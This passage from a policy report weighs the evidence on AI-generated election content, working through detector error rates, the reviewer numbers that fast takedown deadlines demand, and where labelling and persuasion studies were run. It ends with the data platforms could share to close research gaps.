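Real detectors may do worse than this one. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that detectors still have difficulty with images from AI models that were not covered in their training.

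Human reviewers can correct many of the errors if they have time. Suppose half of the 108,900 flags in the original example arrive between 7 p.m. and 10 p.m., and each takes five minutes to review. That is about 4,500 hours of work. If the platform has three hours to decide on each item, it must finish by 1 a.m. and needs about 760 reviewers. With 36 hours, it needs about 120. A company that does not want to employ 760 people for one evening can remove flagged posts automatically, which in this example would take down eleven genuine posts for every fake.

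Careful review does not solve the problem either. If reviewers correctly judged 90 percent of the fakes and 90 percent of the genuine posts, they would remove 8,100 fakes and 9,990 genuine posts.

These numbers do not apply directly to India's three-hour limit, which starts when an official or a court sends a notice about a particular post. Posts that someone has complained about are probably closer to the bottom row of the table than the top. The calculation fits duties that apply before anyone complains, such as India's requirement that large platforms check by technical means whether an upload is synthetic, or Brazil's requirement that they remove some AI content without a court order. Wrongly removing a holiday video does little harm, but a genuine recording of a candidate removed two days before the vote may never regain its audience.

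### Where the evidence comes from

Of the trials described here, only the WhatsApp experiments took place during elections in any of the four countries. The labelling experiments with known locations took place in the United States, Britain and Germany, and the two large chatbot studies in Britain and the United States. Earlier trials in which AI persuaded voters took place in the United States, Canada and Poland, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). People in Brazil and other countries did take part in an earlier test of label wording, and treated "AI-generated" as a fairly neutral term.

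These findings probably apply best to South Korea, which is also a rich democracy where people use feeds and news portals, and less well to India and Indonesia. The German participants had an average age of 31, and 60 percent had a degree. A voter in Uttar Pradesh who receives a clip from a cousin in a family group may pay more attention to the cousin than to a label. The label may also be missing, since a screenshot can easily remove the hidden metadata that identifies an AI image.

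### The data that platforms hold

Researchers cannot fill these gaps alone. On a live platform they can post, send messages or buy advertisements, but they have little control over how the company distributes content, as *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) explains. In *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels*, Tech Policy Press published a call for platforms and AI developers to share more data on how labels affect audiences. Four kinds of data would answer most of the open questions:

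- **Labels:** results from trials in which a platform shows a label to some users and not to others, or varies its size and wording, with views and shares for each group. Withholding labels during a campaign would be hard to defend, so companies would have to run the trials at other times.
- **Removal speed:** for each removed post, the time of upload, notice and removal, with hourly views. For India, the same figures for January and March 2026 would show how much exposure the three-hour limit prevented.
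- **Errors:** the number of flags, appeals and reversals, and an independent check of a random sample of uploads, including those that no detector flagged. Without the unflagged ones, nobody can estimate how many fakes get through.
- **Repeat exposure:** how many different people saw each fake, and how many of them later saw a correction.

Meta, Google and X already record most of this for their public platforms. Research on WhatsApp would still depend on volunteers who donate their messages.
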